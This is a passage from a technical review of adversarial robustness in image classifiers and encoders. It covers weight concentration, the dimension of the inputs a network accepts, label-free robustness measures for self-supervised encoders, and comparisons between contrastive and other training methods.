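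The fall in the per-pixel change isn't surprising. An attacker can always enlarge a perturbation along with the picture, which leaves the average change per pixel the same. If the network treats the enlarged picture as it treated the small one, the extra pixels can only give the attacker further options. (The networks in the table were trained separately, so this reasoning applies to them only loosely.)

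According to some theorems, nearly every input in high dimensions must also have an adversarial example close by, whatever the classifier. These theorems assume that each class spreads widely over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating the volume of a box around each class. The average box for the seed pictures had a volume of about e^(−0.80n) at 32 pixels per side and e^(−2.91n) at 96, where n is the number of values per picture. Real classes occupy a vanishing share of the space, so the theorem the researchers examined gives no useful prediction. They leave open whether the trend in their experiments comes from geometry or network design.

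### Weights concentrated in a few directions

Developers often shrink a trained network by deleting neurons or by replacing its matrices with simpler ones. This works best when a few neurons or directions dominate. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied how such dominance affects robustness. They varied how unevenly weight sizes were distributed and mostly compared networks before any deletion, so the number of weights stayed the same.

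A matrix stretches its input by different factors along a set of perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and σ₁ is the spectral norm. Their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so the Frobenius norm plays the part of the fixed gain allowance in the two-channel encoder. Suppose someone keeps the k largest singular values and discards the rest. Let e be the share of the total that this loses, and let β measure how unequal the kept values are, with σ_k = (1 − β)σ₁. For a matrix with h rows and columns, Barsbey and colleagues prove

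$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-e}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W\|_F$$

The bound follows from the sum of the kept values, which is (1 − e) times the total. Each kept value is at least (1 − β)σ₁, so their sum is also at least k(1 − β)σ₁. Rearranging bounds σ₁ in terms of the total, which is at most √h times the Frobenius norm.

In the author's own example, two matrices each have four singular values and a Frobenius norm of 2. The even matrix has four values of 1, while the uneven one has one value of 1.9 and three of 0.36. An input change of length ε can move the output of the even matrix by up to ε and that of the uneven one by up to 1.9ε. Keeping only the largest singular value (k = 1) loses 75% of the sum of the values for the even matrix but 36% for the uneven one, so the uneven matrix is easier to compress. The bound is 1 for the even matrix and 2.55 for the uneven one.

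That second figure is looser than the obvious limit, since no matrix stretches anything by more than its Frobenius norm. And an upper bound that rises doesn't prove that the network becomes more fragile. Barsbey and colleagues supply the missing half for a single layer with a lower bound,

$$\|W\|_2 \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{1-he^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F$$

If keeping only the k largest singular values of W loses almost nothing, the largest must be at least about ‖W‖_F/√k. For a fixed ‖W‖_F, this lower bound on the largest gain rises as k falls.

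A similar argument applies to networks in which a few neurons dominate. If each input to a neuron changes by up to ε, the neuron's output before the activation function can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. When a few neurons hold most of the weight, this sum is large for those neurons, and an ℓ∞ attack can exploit that.

For a whole encoder, the layers' bounds multiply. The product would be far too pessimistic, because it assumes that the direction each layer amplifies most is also the one the next layer amplifies most. Barsbey and colleagues therefore add a factor A_l for each pair of neighbouring layers, which is small when their dominant directions don't line up:

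$$L \;\le\; \prod_{l}\left(\frac{1-e}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W^{l}\|_F\right)\prod_{l} A_l$$

For a two-class problem with logistic loss, the average loss under attack exceeds the clean loss by at most the product of the attack budget, this bound and the ℓ2 norm of the final classifier's weights. In a small network on MNIST, the bound was about ten times the measured difference, but the two had a correlation of 0.947.

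### What concentration did in experiments

The clearest experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons, trained on MNIST with a penalty on the sum of a weight matrix's singular values. The researchers rescaled the matrix after every update to keep its Frobenius norm fixed. As the penalty grew, the network could lose more of its smaller singular values without a drop in clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations also lined up more closely with the dominant singular directions and changed the representation by a larger proportion.

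For larger networks, Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained transformers with a penalty that concentrates the weights in a few neurons. The table uses an attack budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, which would have reduced every row to nearly zero. Swin is a variant of the vision transformer.

| Penalty | ViT on CIFAR-10, clean | ViT, under attack | Swin on SVHN, clean | Swin, under attack |
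|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin figures are more informative because clean accuracy barely changed while accuracy under attack fell by 30 points. This doesn't fit the idea that networks become more fragile as a result of becoming more accurate.

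Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but the more concentrated networks were still less robust than the others. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the penalty, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on top. The new classifier was less robust when the encoder was more concentrated. They also fine-tuned a CLIP encoder on captioned photographs with the same kind of penalty, and it became easier to attack when it classified ImageNet pictures. These are the study's most important results for anyone who reuses encoders, because the weakness is in the representation and therefore affects every later task.

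Barsbey and colleagues separated high gain in a few directions from high gain in general by either concentrating the weights at a fixed overall size or increasing their overall size. Both changes made the network easier to attack with a perturbation made for each image, but only concentration made it noticeably easier to fool with one perturbation for all images. This would be expected if the same few directions are sensitive for every image.

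Compression doesn't always reduce robustness. A standard version of the penalty, which also shrinks the weights overall, slightly improved robustness at very low strengths but reduced it at higher ones. Penalising individual weights instead of whole neurons partly offset the damage under ℓ∞ attacks, but not the damage from concentrated singular values. Effects like these may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether compression helps or hurts robustness. Barsbey and colleagues improved the robustness of pruned networks by limiting how far the largest neurons could outgrow the other dominant ones, but they doubt that any such method can remove the problem completely.

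### The images a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured a different kind of dimension, that of the set of all inputs a network assigns to each class with more than 90% confidence. Most of these inputs aren't photographs of anything. To sample them, the researchers started from random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and took gradient steps that raised the network's confidence until it passed 90%. They then computed the participation ratio of up to a million samples.

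The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for the real photographs in a class. A second method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues argue that, because volume grows exponentially with dimension, the network classifies as cats exponentially many images that no person would.

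They propose this as the cause of adversarial examples, because a set that fills nearly all of image space passes close to every image. To make the idea precise, they replaced the accepted set with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image x to the ellipsoid is about

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}^2\right] \;\approx\; \frac{D-d}{6} + \left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}\right)^2$$

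where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The sixth comes from the variance of a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, which is 1/12. Both the image and the ellipsoid's centre are random, so each coordinate of the difference between them has variance 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the image can't get any closer, and those directions contribute the first term. In the other d directions only the part of the distance beyond the ellipsoid's radius counts.

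With D = 3,072, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid with large radii is at a squared distance of about 509, almost as far as another random image, which is at 512. With d = 1,536, the squared distance is 256. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues report about 50, while the formula, which treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, gives about 11 with their radii. Both are too far for a real attack, since changing every number in the image by 8/255 gives a squared length of only 3. The model therefore explains why the distance falls with dimension, but it doesn't account for adversarial examples on its own.

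### Eighteen networks and a correlation

The theory predicts that more robust networks should accept lower-dimensional sets, and that random images should lie further from those sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench collection. Both patterns appeared clearly in their plots, and robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends. These are the figures they give for four of the CIFAR-10 networks:

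| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio of accepted images | Recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | none |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | none |
| 60.04% | 289 (horse) and 307 (dog) in its recognisable classes | horse, dog |
| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog) and 140 (horse) in its recognisable classes | deer, dog, horse |

Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, averaged over classes. The recognisable samples began as noise, and the network's gradient alone turned them into images resembling a deer or a horse.

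The correlation has several other possible explanations. For example, adversarial training could produce both robustness and a lower participation ratio without either causing the other. Nobody has yet lowered the dimension directly and checked whether robustness increases.

Using a fixed 90% confidence threshold is another difficulty, because ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on test photographs, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident even when they are right. Inputs that reach the threshold are therefore typical for an ordinary network but extreme for a robust one, which will tend to make the robust network's set smaller.

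The sampling method also makes the measured dimension depend on how far the accepted images are from the starting noise. If a network accepts images very near the starting noise, the samples are still mostly noise, and noise varies in every direction. By the author's calculation, a million pictures of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's. At ImageNet's size the same calculation gives about 130,800, and Salvatore and colleagues report over 130,000. These figures show that the network accepts images close to almost any noise picture, but they don't measure the shape of the accepted set independently of its distance from the noise.

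Strictly speaking, the accepted set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, because a network that is more than 90% confident in an image stays above 90% after a small enough change in any direction. Networks can differ only in how evenly the samples spread, which the participation ratio measures. People also recognise cats in drawings, noisy pictures and photographs nobody has taken, so the set of images they would accept must be larger than the collections of photographs that the figure of 10 to 20 describes.

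### CLIP accepts noise as a bedroom

CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues used captions instead. They counted an image as accepted if the cosine similarity between its representation and the caption's was at least 0.6. This threshold is high, since photographs reach only about 0.3 with a short caption that describes them, and noise reaches about 0.25.

For images of CIFAR-10's size, the samples had a participation ratio of 2,650 for "a photo of a cat" and 2,652 for "a photo of a truck", compared with 10 and 11 for real photographs. At CLIP's full input size of 150,528 numbers, the ratio was above 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", compared with about 20 for photographs of those scenes. All the samples looked like noise, yet such an image can match a caption twice as well as a real photograph does.

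A caption of random letters gave the same dimension as the meaningful ones, so the measurement shows little about how CLIP represents bedrooms in particular. It mainly shows that an attacker can steer this encoder's output almost anywhere from almost any starting image. Salvatore and colleagues tested only ordinary CLIP encoders, so these results don't show whether the dimension would be lower for a more robust CLIP.

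### Why low dimension can mean opposite things

Barsbey and colleagues found that a network becomes fragile when it is made to respond strongly in fewer directions. Salvatore and colleagues found that robust networks have fewer dimensions, but they measured a different kind of dimension, the directions in which an image can vary without the network rejecting it.

A simple model, the author's own, shows how the two are related. Suppose a classifier takes r independent measurements of an image and accepts it if and only if all of them have the right values. Accepted images can then vary freely in the remaining D − r directions. If those directions are wide enough, the distance formula gives a squared distance of r/6. With one measurement, the accepted set has 3,071 dimensions, and a random image is typically about 0.4 away, less than the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With 3,052 measurements, the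 set has 20 dimensions and the distance is about 22.6.

A network dominated by a few directions is close to the r = 1 case. It responds strongly to very little of the image, so it accepts a huge set of images, and one well-chosen perturbation is enough to move an image into that set. Concentrated weights and high-dimensional accepted sets may therefore be two descriptions of the same weakness, which would make the studies' results consistent. This is a conjecture, because Barsbey and colleagues didn't measure their networks' accepted sets. It also can't fully explain the weakness, since ordinary networks without any concentration penalty also accept nearly everything.

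The pixels that Bai and colleagues inserted increase the number of inputs, but not the amount of information about the picture or the number of weights. If the network ignores them, as it probably did in the four cases above, they make no difference to an attack. If the filters use them, an attacker can change 24 more inputs for every original pixel, none of which varied in the training data. That is a good reason for a system to fix or discard any input that should never change, but it isn't evidence about how much a representation can hold.

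### Number of weights

None of these studies varied network size on its own. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs a larger network than ordinary training, which they attributed to the more complicated boundary of a robust classifier. The model with r measurements also suggests that robustness needs a larger network, because checking thousands of properties of an image presumably takes more weights than checking a few.

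Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, put a number on the requirement. Suppose a network with p weights fits n training examples, each consisting of d numbers, and fits them more closely than the random noise in their labels should allow. Then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

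On data spread through d dimensions in the way the theorem assumes, a single fixed function with Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same output for most inputs, typically varying by about L/√d. The chance that it matches the noise in n labels is therefore roughly e^(−nd/L²). A family of functions with p adjustable weights contains, in effect, about e^p different functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

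About n weights can be enough to fit n labels, but a smooth fit needs about nd. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training pictures of d = 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. The lower limit on L is about ten times higher for a network with 1.5 million weights than for one with 150 million. A smooth fit probably needs fewer than 154 million weights, because pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The law sets only a lower limit on L, so a large network can be smooth but isn't guaranteed to be, and ordinary training of large networks still gives robust accuracies near zero.

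Fitting the training set robustly is also easier than being robust on new images. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that, when two classes are well separated, a network whose size grows roughly in proportion to nd can classify every training example correctly under attack. For some data distributions, however, low error under attack on new examples requires a size exponential in d, even when the classes are linearly separable. If the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, a size exponential in k is enough, but the worst case still requires exponential growth.

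These results concern the hardest data that satisfy the assumptions, and photographs may be much easier. They still explain how a perfectly robust classifier could exist for separated classes, as Yang and colleagues argue, even though no practical network comes near it. The classifier may be too complicated for a network of reasonable size.

Experiments since then don't show that size is the main obstacle. The 2024 scaling study, which still ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 in April 2026, also beat the previous best method with a smaller model. Its networks trained on so many synthetic images that they didn't have to fit all the labels closely, so Bubeck and Sellke's law doesn't directly determine their size.

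The 2026 experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues allow a rougher comparison, because the four network designs differ in many ways besides size. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at almost every resolution on the seed and food pictures. In identifying which image generator had made a picture, the much smaller MobileNet was the most robust at the two lowest resolutions.

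The largest of the four designs, a CLIP encoder with a small classifier on top, did badly on the seed pictures. The encoder stayed frozen, so adversarial training could change only the classifier. At 64 pixels per side, a typical change of about half a brightness level per pixel value was enough to fool it, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 required four levels. Zhu and colleagues had found the same limit in their much smaller encoders.

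## Measuring robustness without labels: seven image encoders

Since a later classifier can't repair a fragile encoder, someone choosing an encoder would like to measure its robustness before settling on a task. Robust accuracy can't provide this, because it needs labels. Zhu and colleagues' representation vulnerability needs no labels but requires an estimate of mutual information. Petrov and Kwiatkowska proposed the first general set of measures based only on distances between representations, and tried them on seven image encoders. (The one earlier method they cite, from the same year, covers only encoders trained contrastively.)

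### Why raw distances mislead

As in the two-channel example, the distance d(f(x̂), f(x)) between the representations of an image x and its attacked version x̂ means little on its own as a measure of robustness. Multiplying every output by 10 makes the distance ten times as large without making the encoder any less robust.

Ranking by raw distance can also put trained encoders in the wrong order. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) fitted linear classifiers to two adversarially trained encoders, one trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. On Intel Image, a set of photographs, attacks moved the first encoder's representations by 1.05 on average and the second's by 2.75, but the classifier's loss rose by 0.47 with the first encoder and by only 0.14 with the second. This isn't a controlled comparison, because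 the encoders differ in more than scale.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore compare each shift with the distances between the representations of ordinary images.

### Attacks without a target

Suppose an encoder outputs one number, and that it places images A, B, C and D at 0, 2, 3 and 7. An attacker can shift any of these representations by up to 1.8. (This example is the author's own.)

The universal quantile is the share of clean image pairs that are no further apart than the attack's shift:

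$$q = \mathbb{P}_{x',x''}\left[d(f(x'),f(x'')) \le d(f(\hat x),f(x))\right]$$

The six distances between the four images are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. Only one is at most 1.8, so q is 1/6, or 17%.

This doesn't take account of how crowded the neighbourhood is. If the attack pushes A up to 1.8, A is now closer to B and C than to its own original position. If it pushes D down to 5.2, the original D is still the nearest image. The breakaway risk captures the difference:

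$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\left[d(f(\hat x),f(x')) < d(f(\hat x),f(x))\right]$$

For A it is 2/3 and for D it is 0, although both shifts have the same universal quantile.

In a large collection the breakaway risk can look tiny even when the attack works very well. A risk of 0.04% among a million images means that about 400 of them are closer to the attacked image than its original is. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is stricter. It is the share of n attacked images for which no other clean image is closer than the original:

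$$\frac1n\sum_x \mathbf{1}\left[\text{no } x'\ne x \text{ has } d(f(x'),f(\hat x)) < d(f(x),f(\hat x))\right]$$

In the example A fails this test and D passes, so the accuracy over those two images is 50%.

### Attacks aimed at another image

An impersonation attack tries to give one image the representation of another. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) reports targeted attacks that work against encoders from ten label-free training methods, without access to the later task or its data. Write x̂ᵢ→ⱼ for image i after an attack that steers it towards image j. The relative quantile, which is a ratio despite its name, is the share of the original distance that remains:

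$$\frac{d(f(\hat x_{i\to j}),f(x_j))}{d(f(x_i),f(x_j))}$$

Steering A towards B reduces the distance between them from 2 to 0.2, so the ratio of remaining to original distance is 0.1. Steering A towards D reduces the distance between those two from 7 to 5.2, a ratio of 0.74.

For the overlap risk, the attacker steers both images of a pair towards each other. They overlap if the attacked j ends up closer to i's original representation than the attacked i does:

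$$\mathbb{P}_{x_i,x_j}\left[u < v\right], \qquad u = d(f(\hat x_{j\to i}),f(x_i)), \quad v = d(f(\hat x_{i\to j}),f(x_i))$$

A and B overlap, because the attacked B reaches 0.2 and the attacked A reaches 1.8. A and D don't, because the attacked D only gets down to 5.2. The adversarial margin adds the size of the violation, by dividing the difference between these two distances by the original distance between the images:

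$$\frac{u - v}{d(f(x_i),f(x_j))}$$

For A and B the margin is (0.2 − 1.8)/2 = −0.8, and the negative value means they overlap. For A and D it is (5.2 − 1.8)/7 = 0.49.

All of these measures treat any two different photographs as worth telling apart. Petrov and Kwiatkowska defend this by arguing that an attacked image looks the same as its original, so it should stay closer to the original than to any other photograph, however similar. That requirement is sensible for finding copied pictures but too strict for sorting cats from dogs, where it doesn't matter if an attack makes one cat look like another to the encoder.

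A useless encoder can also get a perfect score. If it gives every image the same representation, every distance is zero, so its breakaway and overlap risks are both 0%. Petrov and Kwiatkowska recommend publishing the measures with the accuracy of a linear probe, which would reveal such an encoder.

### Certified radius

Attacks that follow gradients can miss a weakness when the gradients are masked, as the codec experiments showed. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore add a measure that doesn't use gradients, based on a method called center smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise η to an image many times and looks for the smallest ball in representation space that contains at least half of the results:

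$$r(x) = \min\left\{r : \mathbb{P}_\eta\left[\|f(x+\eta)-c\|_2\le r\right]\ge \tfrac12 \text{ for some centre } c\right\}$$

If five noisy copies land at −0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 1.5, the shortest interval that holds three of them runs from −0.1 to 0.2, so the radius is 0.15. A smaller radius is better, and the benchmark converts it into a universal quantile to make it comparable between encoders. The guarantee applies to a smoothed encoder that outputs the centre of the ball, but the encoder that people download may still have a weak direction that random noise almost never hits.

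The benchmark also reports an "average certified radius", for which larger is better. A certified radius is a distance within which changes to the input image provably don't change the answer of a noise-smoothed linear probe. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the probe gives its usual answer on a noisy copy with probability p, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. This measure isn't label-free, because the probe is trained with labels.

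### Why the attack can't start at the clean image

Label-free PGD steps uphill on the distance between the original and attacked representations. The gradient of the squared distance is

$$\nabla_{\hat x}\,\|f(\hat x)-f(x)\|_2^2 = 2\,J(\hat x)^\top\left(f(\hat x)-f(x)\right)$$

where J is the encoder's Jacobian. At x̂ = x the bracket is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. (The unsquared distance has a sharp point there, as |t| does at t = 0, and no gradient at all.) A classifier's loss is different, because it usually has a slope at the clean image.

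The attack therefore starts from the image plus random noise. After a small displacement η, the representation has moved by about Jη, so the gradient is about 2JᵀJη. For example, if an encoder multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 1, a displacement of (0.01, 0.01) gives a gradient of (0.08, 0.02), which points mostly along the first input. Repeated steps along the gradient turn towards the direction that the encoder stretches most, and near the image it stretches that direction by the spectral norm of J. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack uses only the gradient's signs, so it searches instead for the most damaging combination of full-sized pixel changes. A targeted attack doesn't need noise to get a nonzero gradient, because its distance to the target isn't zero at the start.

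### The benchmark

All seven encoders use the ResNet-50 architecture. One was trained with labels, and the other six were trained with different label-free methods. Petrov and Kwiatkowska attacked 1,000 images from PASS, a collection of photographs without people. For the overlap risk, they attacked 1,000 pairs of images from the same collection. They measured probe accuracy on ImageNet and impersonation on pictures of cats and dogs.

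| Encoder | Probe accuracy | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Median margin | Impersonation, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 74.1% | 0.120% | 92.5% | −18.6% | 89.9% |
| MOCOv2 | 67.4% | 0.254% | 91.8% | −16.5% | 76.4% |
| SimCLR | 67.2% | 0.039% | 45.6% | 1.2% | 88.6% |
| SimSiam | 62.7% | 0.146% | 40.7% | 1.6% | 80.6% |
| AMDIM | 62.3% | 0.414% | 34.3% | 2.7% | 91.0% |
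| PixPro | 58.0% | 0.190% | 39.6% | 4.1% | 86.7% |
| MOCO with altered negatives | 49.7% | 0.211% | 93.5% | −27.2% | 85.6% |

No encoder is best on every measure. AMDIM has the highest breakaway risk but the lowest overlap risk. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 0.0% or 0.1% for every encoder, so it doesn't distinguish them.

Probe accuracy doesn't predict overlap risk among these encoders either. SimCLR and MOCOv2 have almost the same probe accuracy, but MOCOv2's overlap risk is twice as high. The most and least accurate encoders in the table have nearly equal overlap risks. If probe accuracy is a rough guide to how much usable information an encoder keeps, these results give little support to the idea that keeping more of it makes an encoder easier to attack.

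The last column gives more reason to doubt the measures themselves. AMDIM has the lowest overlap risk but the highest impersonation rate, while MOCOv2 has a very high overlap risk but the lowest impersonation rate. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other. By the author's calculation, the rank correlation between overlap risk and impersonation rate is 0.54 when the impersonation attack takes 3 or 10 steps, and −0.32 when it takes 50. With only seven encoders, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

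### How far the attack was allowed to run

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the settings. For the overlap risk, the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it took only ten steps of 0.001, so it could move each pixel at most 0.01 from its random start, a fifth of that limit. The breakaway attack took 25 steps of the same size.

After five untargeted steps, the median universal quantile ranged from 14% for PixPro to 99% for the encoder trained with labels. After 50 steps, it was 99.9% for all seven encoders. These measures therefore describe how quickly an attack can change an encoder's representations more than how far it can eventually change them.

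The same thing happens with targeted attacks. If the relative quantiles of the two attacks on a pair add up to less than 1, the pair must overlap, by the triangle inequality. AMDIM's median relative quantile was 70% after ten steps and 44% after 50, so its overlap risk would probably be much higher than 34.3% in a longer test. The paper's example impersonation images come from an attack with twice the budget and steps ten times as large. If the published impersonation rates were measured with those settings too, it is less surprising that a ten-step overlap score doesn't predict them.

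### Fine-tuning MOCOv2 on attacked images

Petrov and Kwiatkowska then trained MOCOv2 for ten more passes through its data, adding attacked images. They made three versions: one with targeted attacks, one with untargeted attacks, and one with attacks that raise MOCOv2's training loss.

| | Original | Targeted | Untargeted | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
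| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Impersonation, 3 steps | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Impersonation, 50 steps | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

Fine-tuning greatly improved every label-free measure and roughly halved the success rate of short impersonation attacks, but it made almost no difference against 50-step attacks. Someone who looked only at the overlap risk would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had solved the problem.

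On the original encoder, however, the perturbations from the long attacks looked like noise, while on the fine-tuned versions they sometimes resembled features of the target animal. Petrov and Kwiatkowska argue that a person could spot them. In the example images, each pixel value could change by up to 0.10, or about 25 brightness levels, which is about three times the common budget of 8/255. A change that large may make the picture look different from the original, so it is less clear that moving its encoding towards the target is an error.

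The fine-tuned encoder seems to have lost probe accuracy partly because it stopped using fine detail. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska removed fine detail from the test photographs, MOCOv2's lead over the version fine-tuned on targeted attacks shrank from 7.2 points to 3.6, so about half of the lost accuracy depended on that detail.

The same fine-tuning recipe did worse on MOCOv3, a related method applied to a vision transformer. It reduced overlap risk, which is meant to indicate vulnerability to impersonation attacks, from 62.8% to between 4.4% and 9.6%. But the success rate of those attacks rose from 90.2% to about 95% with 50 steps, and from 52% to at least 75% with ten. Breakaway risk also rose. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may have been too low.

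### Do contrastive encoders break more easily?

If one kind of training reliably produced fragile encoders, users could choose by training method and skip these measurements. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, made such a claim about contrastive training, which minimises

$$-\log\frac{s(x,x^+)}{s(x,x^+)+\sum_i s(x,x_i^-)}, \qquad s(x,y)=e^{f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau}$$

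Here x⁺ is an altered copy of x, the x⁻ are other images, and τ is a constant. The representations all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. The loss pulls x and x⁺ together and pushes x away from the x⁻, which spreads the images evenly over the sphere.

Some of the images it pushes away belong to the same class as x. Gupta and colleagues call these false negatives. In their account, pushing images of the same class apart spreads each class out and leaves less room between classes, so a smaller perturbation moves an image into the wrong class. This is a version of the capacity hypothesis, because an even spread preserves distinctions between individual images but narrows the gaps between groups.

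On CIFAR-10, contrastive training separated classes more with labels than without, using the same network design. With labels, images of different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as images of the same class. Without labels, the ratio was 1.19. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 24.3% with labels and from 92.7% to 13.7% without.

Their best evidence comes from changing the supposed cause, by altering the label-free training so that it no longer pushed apart images whose representations were already very similar. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half of the gap, and clean accuracy also rose slightly. But the effect only matters for very small perturbations, since at 8/255 the ordinary encoders had 0.0% robust accuracy whether or not they were trained with labels.

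Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, reached a different conclusion. They attacked linear classifiers on eight ResNet-50 encoders and averaged the results over several attacks, including universal perturbations, which are single changes that the attacker adds to every image. These are their ImageNet results:

| Training method | Contrastive? | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share lost |
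|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | yes | 74.6% | 40.5% | 46% |
| BYOL | no | 74.6% | 38.9% | 48% |
| VICReg | no | 71.3% | 37.0% | 48% |
| Barlow Twins | no | 71.2% | 36.5% | 49% |
| SimCLR | yes | 68.9% | 32.1% | 53% |
| DINO | no | 75.3% | 34.2% | 55% |
| With labels | no | 76.1% | 34.5% | 55% |
| SwAV | no | 75.3% | 32.6% | 57% |

The most robust encoder is contrastive, and the one trained with labels ranks near the bottom for robustness. Çağatan and colleagues also compared distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful link between these distances and robustness. This counts against the last step in Gupta and colleagues' explanation.

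The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the results depend on the network design, the dataset and the attack. Gupta and colleagues tested MoCoV3 as a vision transformer. When Çağatan and colleagues also tested it as a transformer, the share of accuracy it lost rose from 46% to 61%. DINO, however, was more robust as a transformer. In a separate test with a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, Çağatan and colleagues found that the encoder trained with labels lost the smallest share of its accuracy, as Gupta and colleagues would expect.

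"Contrastive" is too broad a category. Three successive versions of MoCo, all contrastive, lost 71%, 52% and 46% of their accuracy. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to extra layers that the later versions use during training, although other settings also changed.

Neither study calculated Petrov and Kwiatkowska's measures, but a rough check is possible for one pair of encoders. SimCLR scores better than the ResNet-50 trained with labels on both breakaway and overlap risk. In Gupta and colleagues' ImageNet test, a PGD attack limited to a quarter of a brightness level cut SimCLR's accuracy from 69.0% to 10.9%, while the accuracy of the network trained with labels fell less, from 76.7% to 28.2%. In the table above, the two encoders are about equal. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used a later version of SimCLR, but their measures would have been a poor guide to choosing between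 these two encoders.

### Comparing scores between encoders

Dividing by typical distances removes differences in overall scale, but not in how encoders weight their coordinates. Suppose an encoder represents image A as (0, 0) and image B as (2, 1), and an attack moves A to (0, 1). The attacked A is at a distance of 1 from its original position and 2 from B. A second encoder is identical except that it multiplies the second coordinate by 10. It puts B at (2, 10) and the attacked A at (0, 10), which is 10 from A's original position and only 2 from B, so the attack counts as a breakaway.

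A linear classifier can undo the multiplication by dividing one weight by 10, so the two encoders support the same linear classifiers, with the same robustness, even though their label-free scores differ. (This example is the author's own, and a classifier trained with a penalty on large weights might not undo the multiplication completely.) Distances are most informative when the program that uses the encoder's output also relies on distances, as an image search does.

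A recent experiment on another kind of score had a similar problem. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, attacked six encoders that match images with text: ordinary CLIP, four versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks, and SigLIP, a separate model. Each attack raised the cosine similarity between an image and a chosen target caption. To test whether an independent ImageNet classifier would also rate the attacked image closer to the target, they measured how much the classifier's score for the target rose relative to other classes, then subtracted the average rise for 16 randomly chosen classes.

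In the first three encoders, the order was exactly reversed. Ordinary CLIP had the highest similarity to the caption after the attack, but its pictures contained the least independent evidence of the target. Yang and Zhou recorded in advance a prediction that this reversal would hold across all six. It didn't. These are the results at a very large budget of 64/255:

| Encoder | Similarity to the caption | Independent evidence | Target among the classifier's top five |
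|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.491 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| FARE | 0.383 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| PMG | 0.321 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TeCoA | 0.321 | 4.98 | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 0.318 | 4.30 | 21.3% |
| SigLIP | 0.280 | 0.35 | 1.3% |

The rank correlation was +0.03, because SigLIP was lowest on both measures. Six encoders are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a user couldn't have used the similarity scores to rank these six by robustness.

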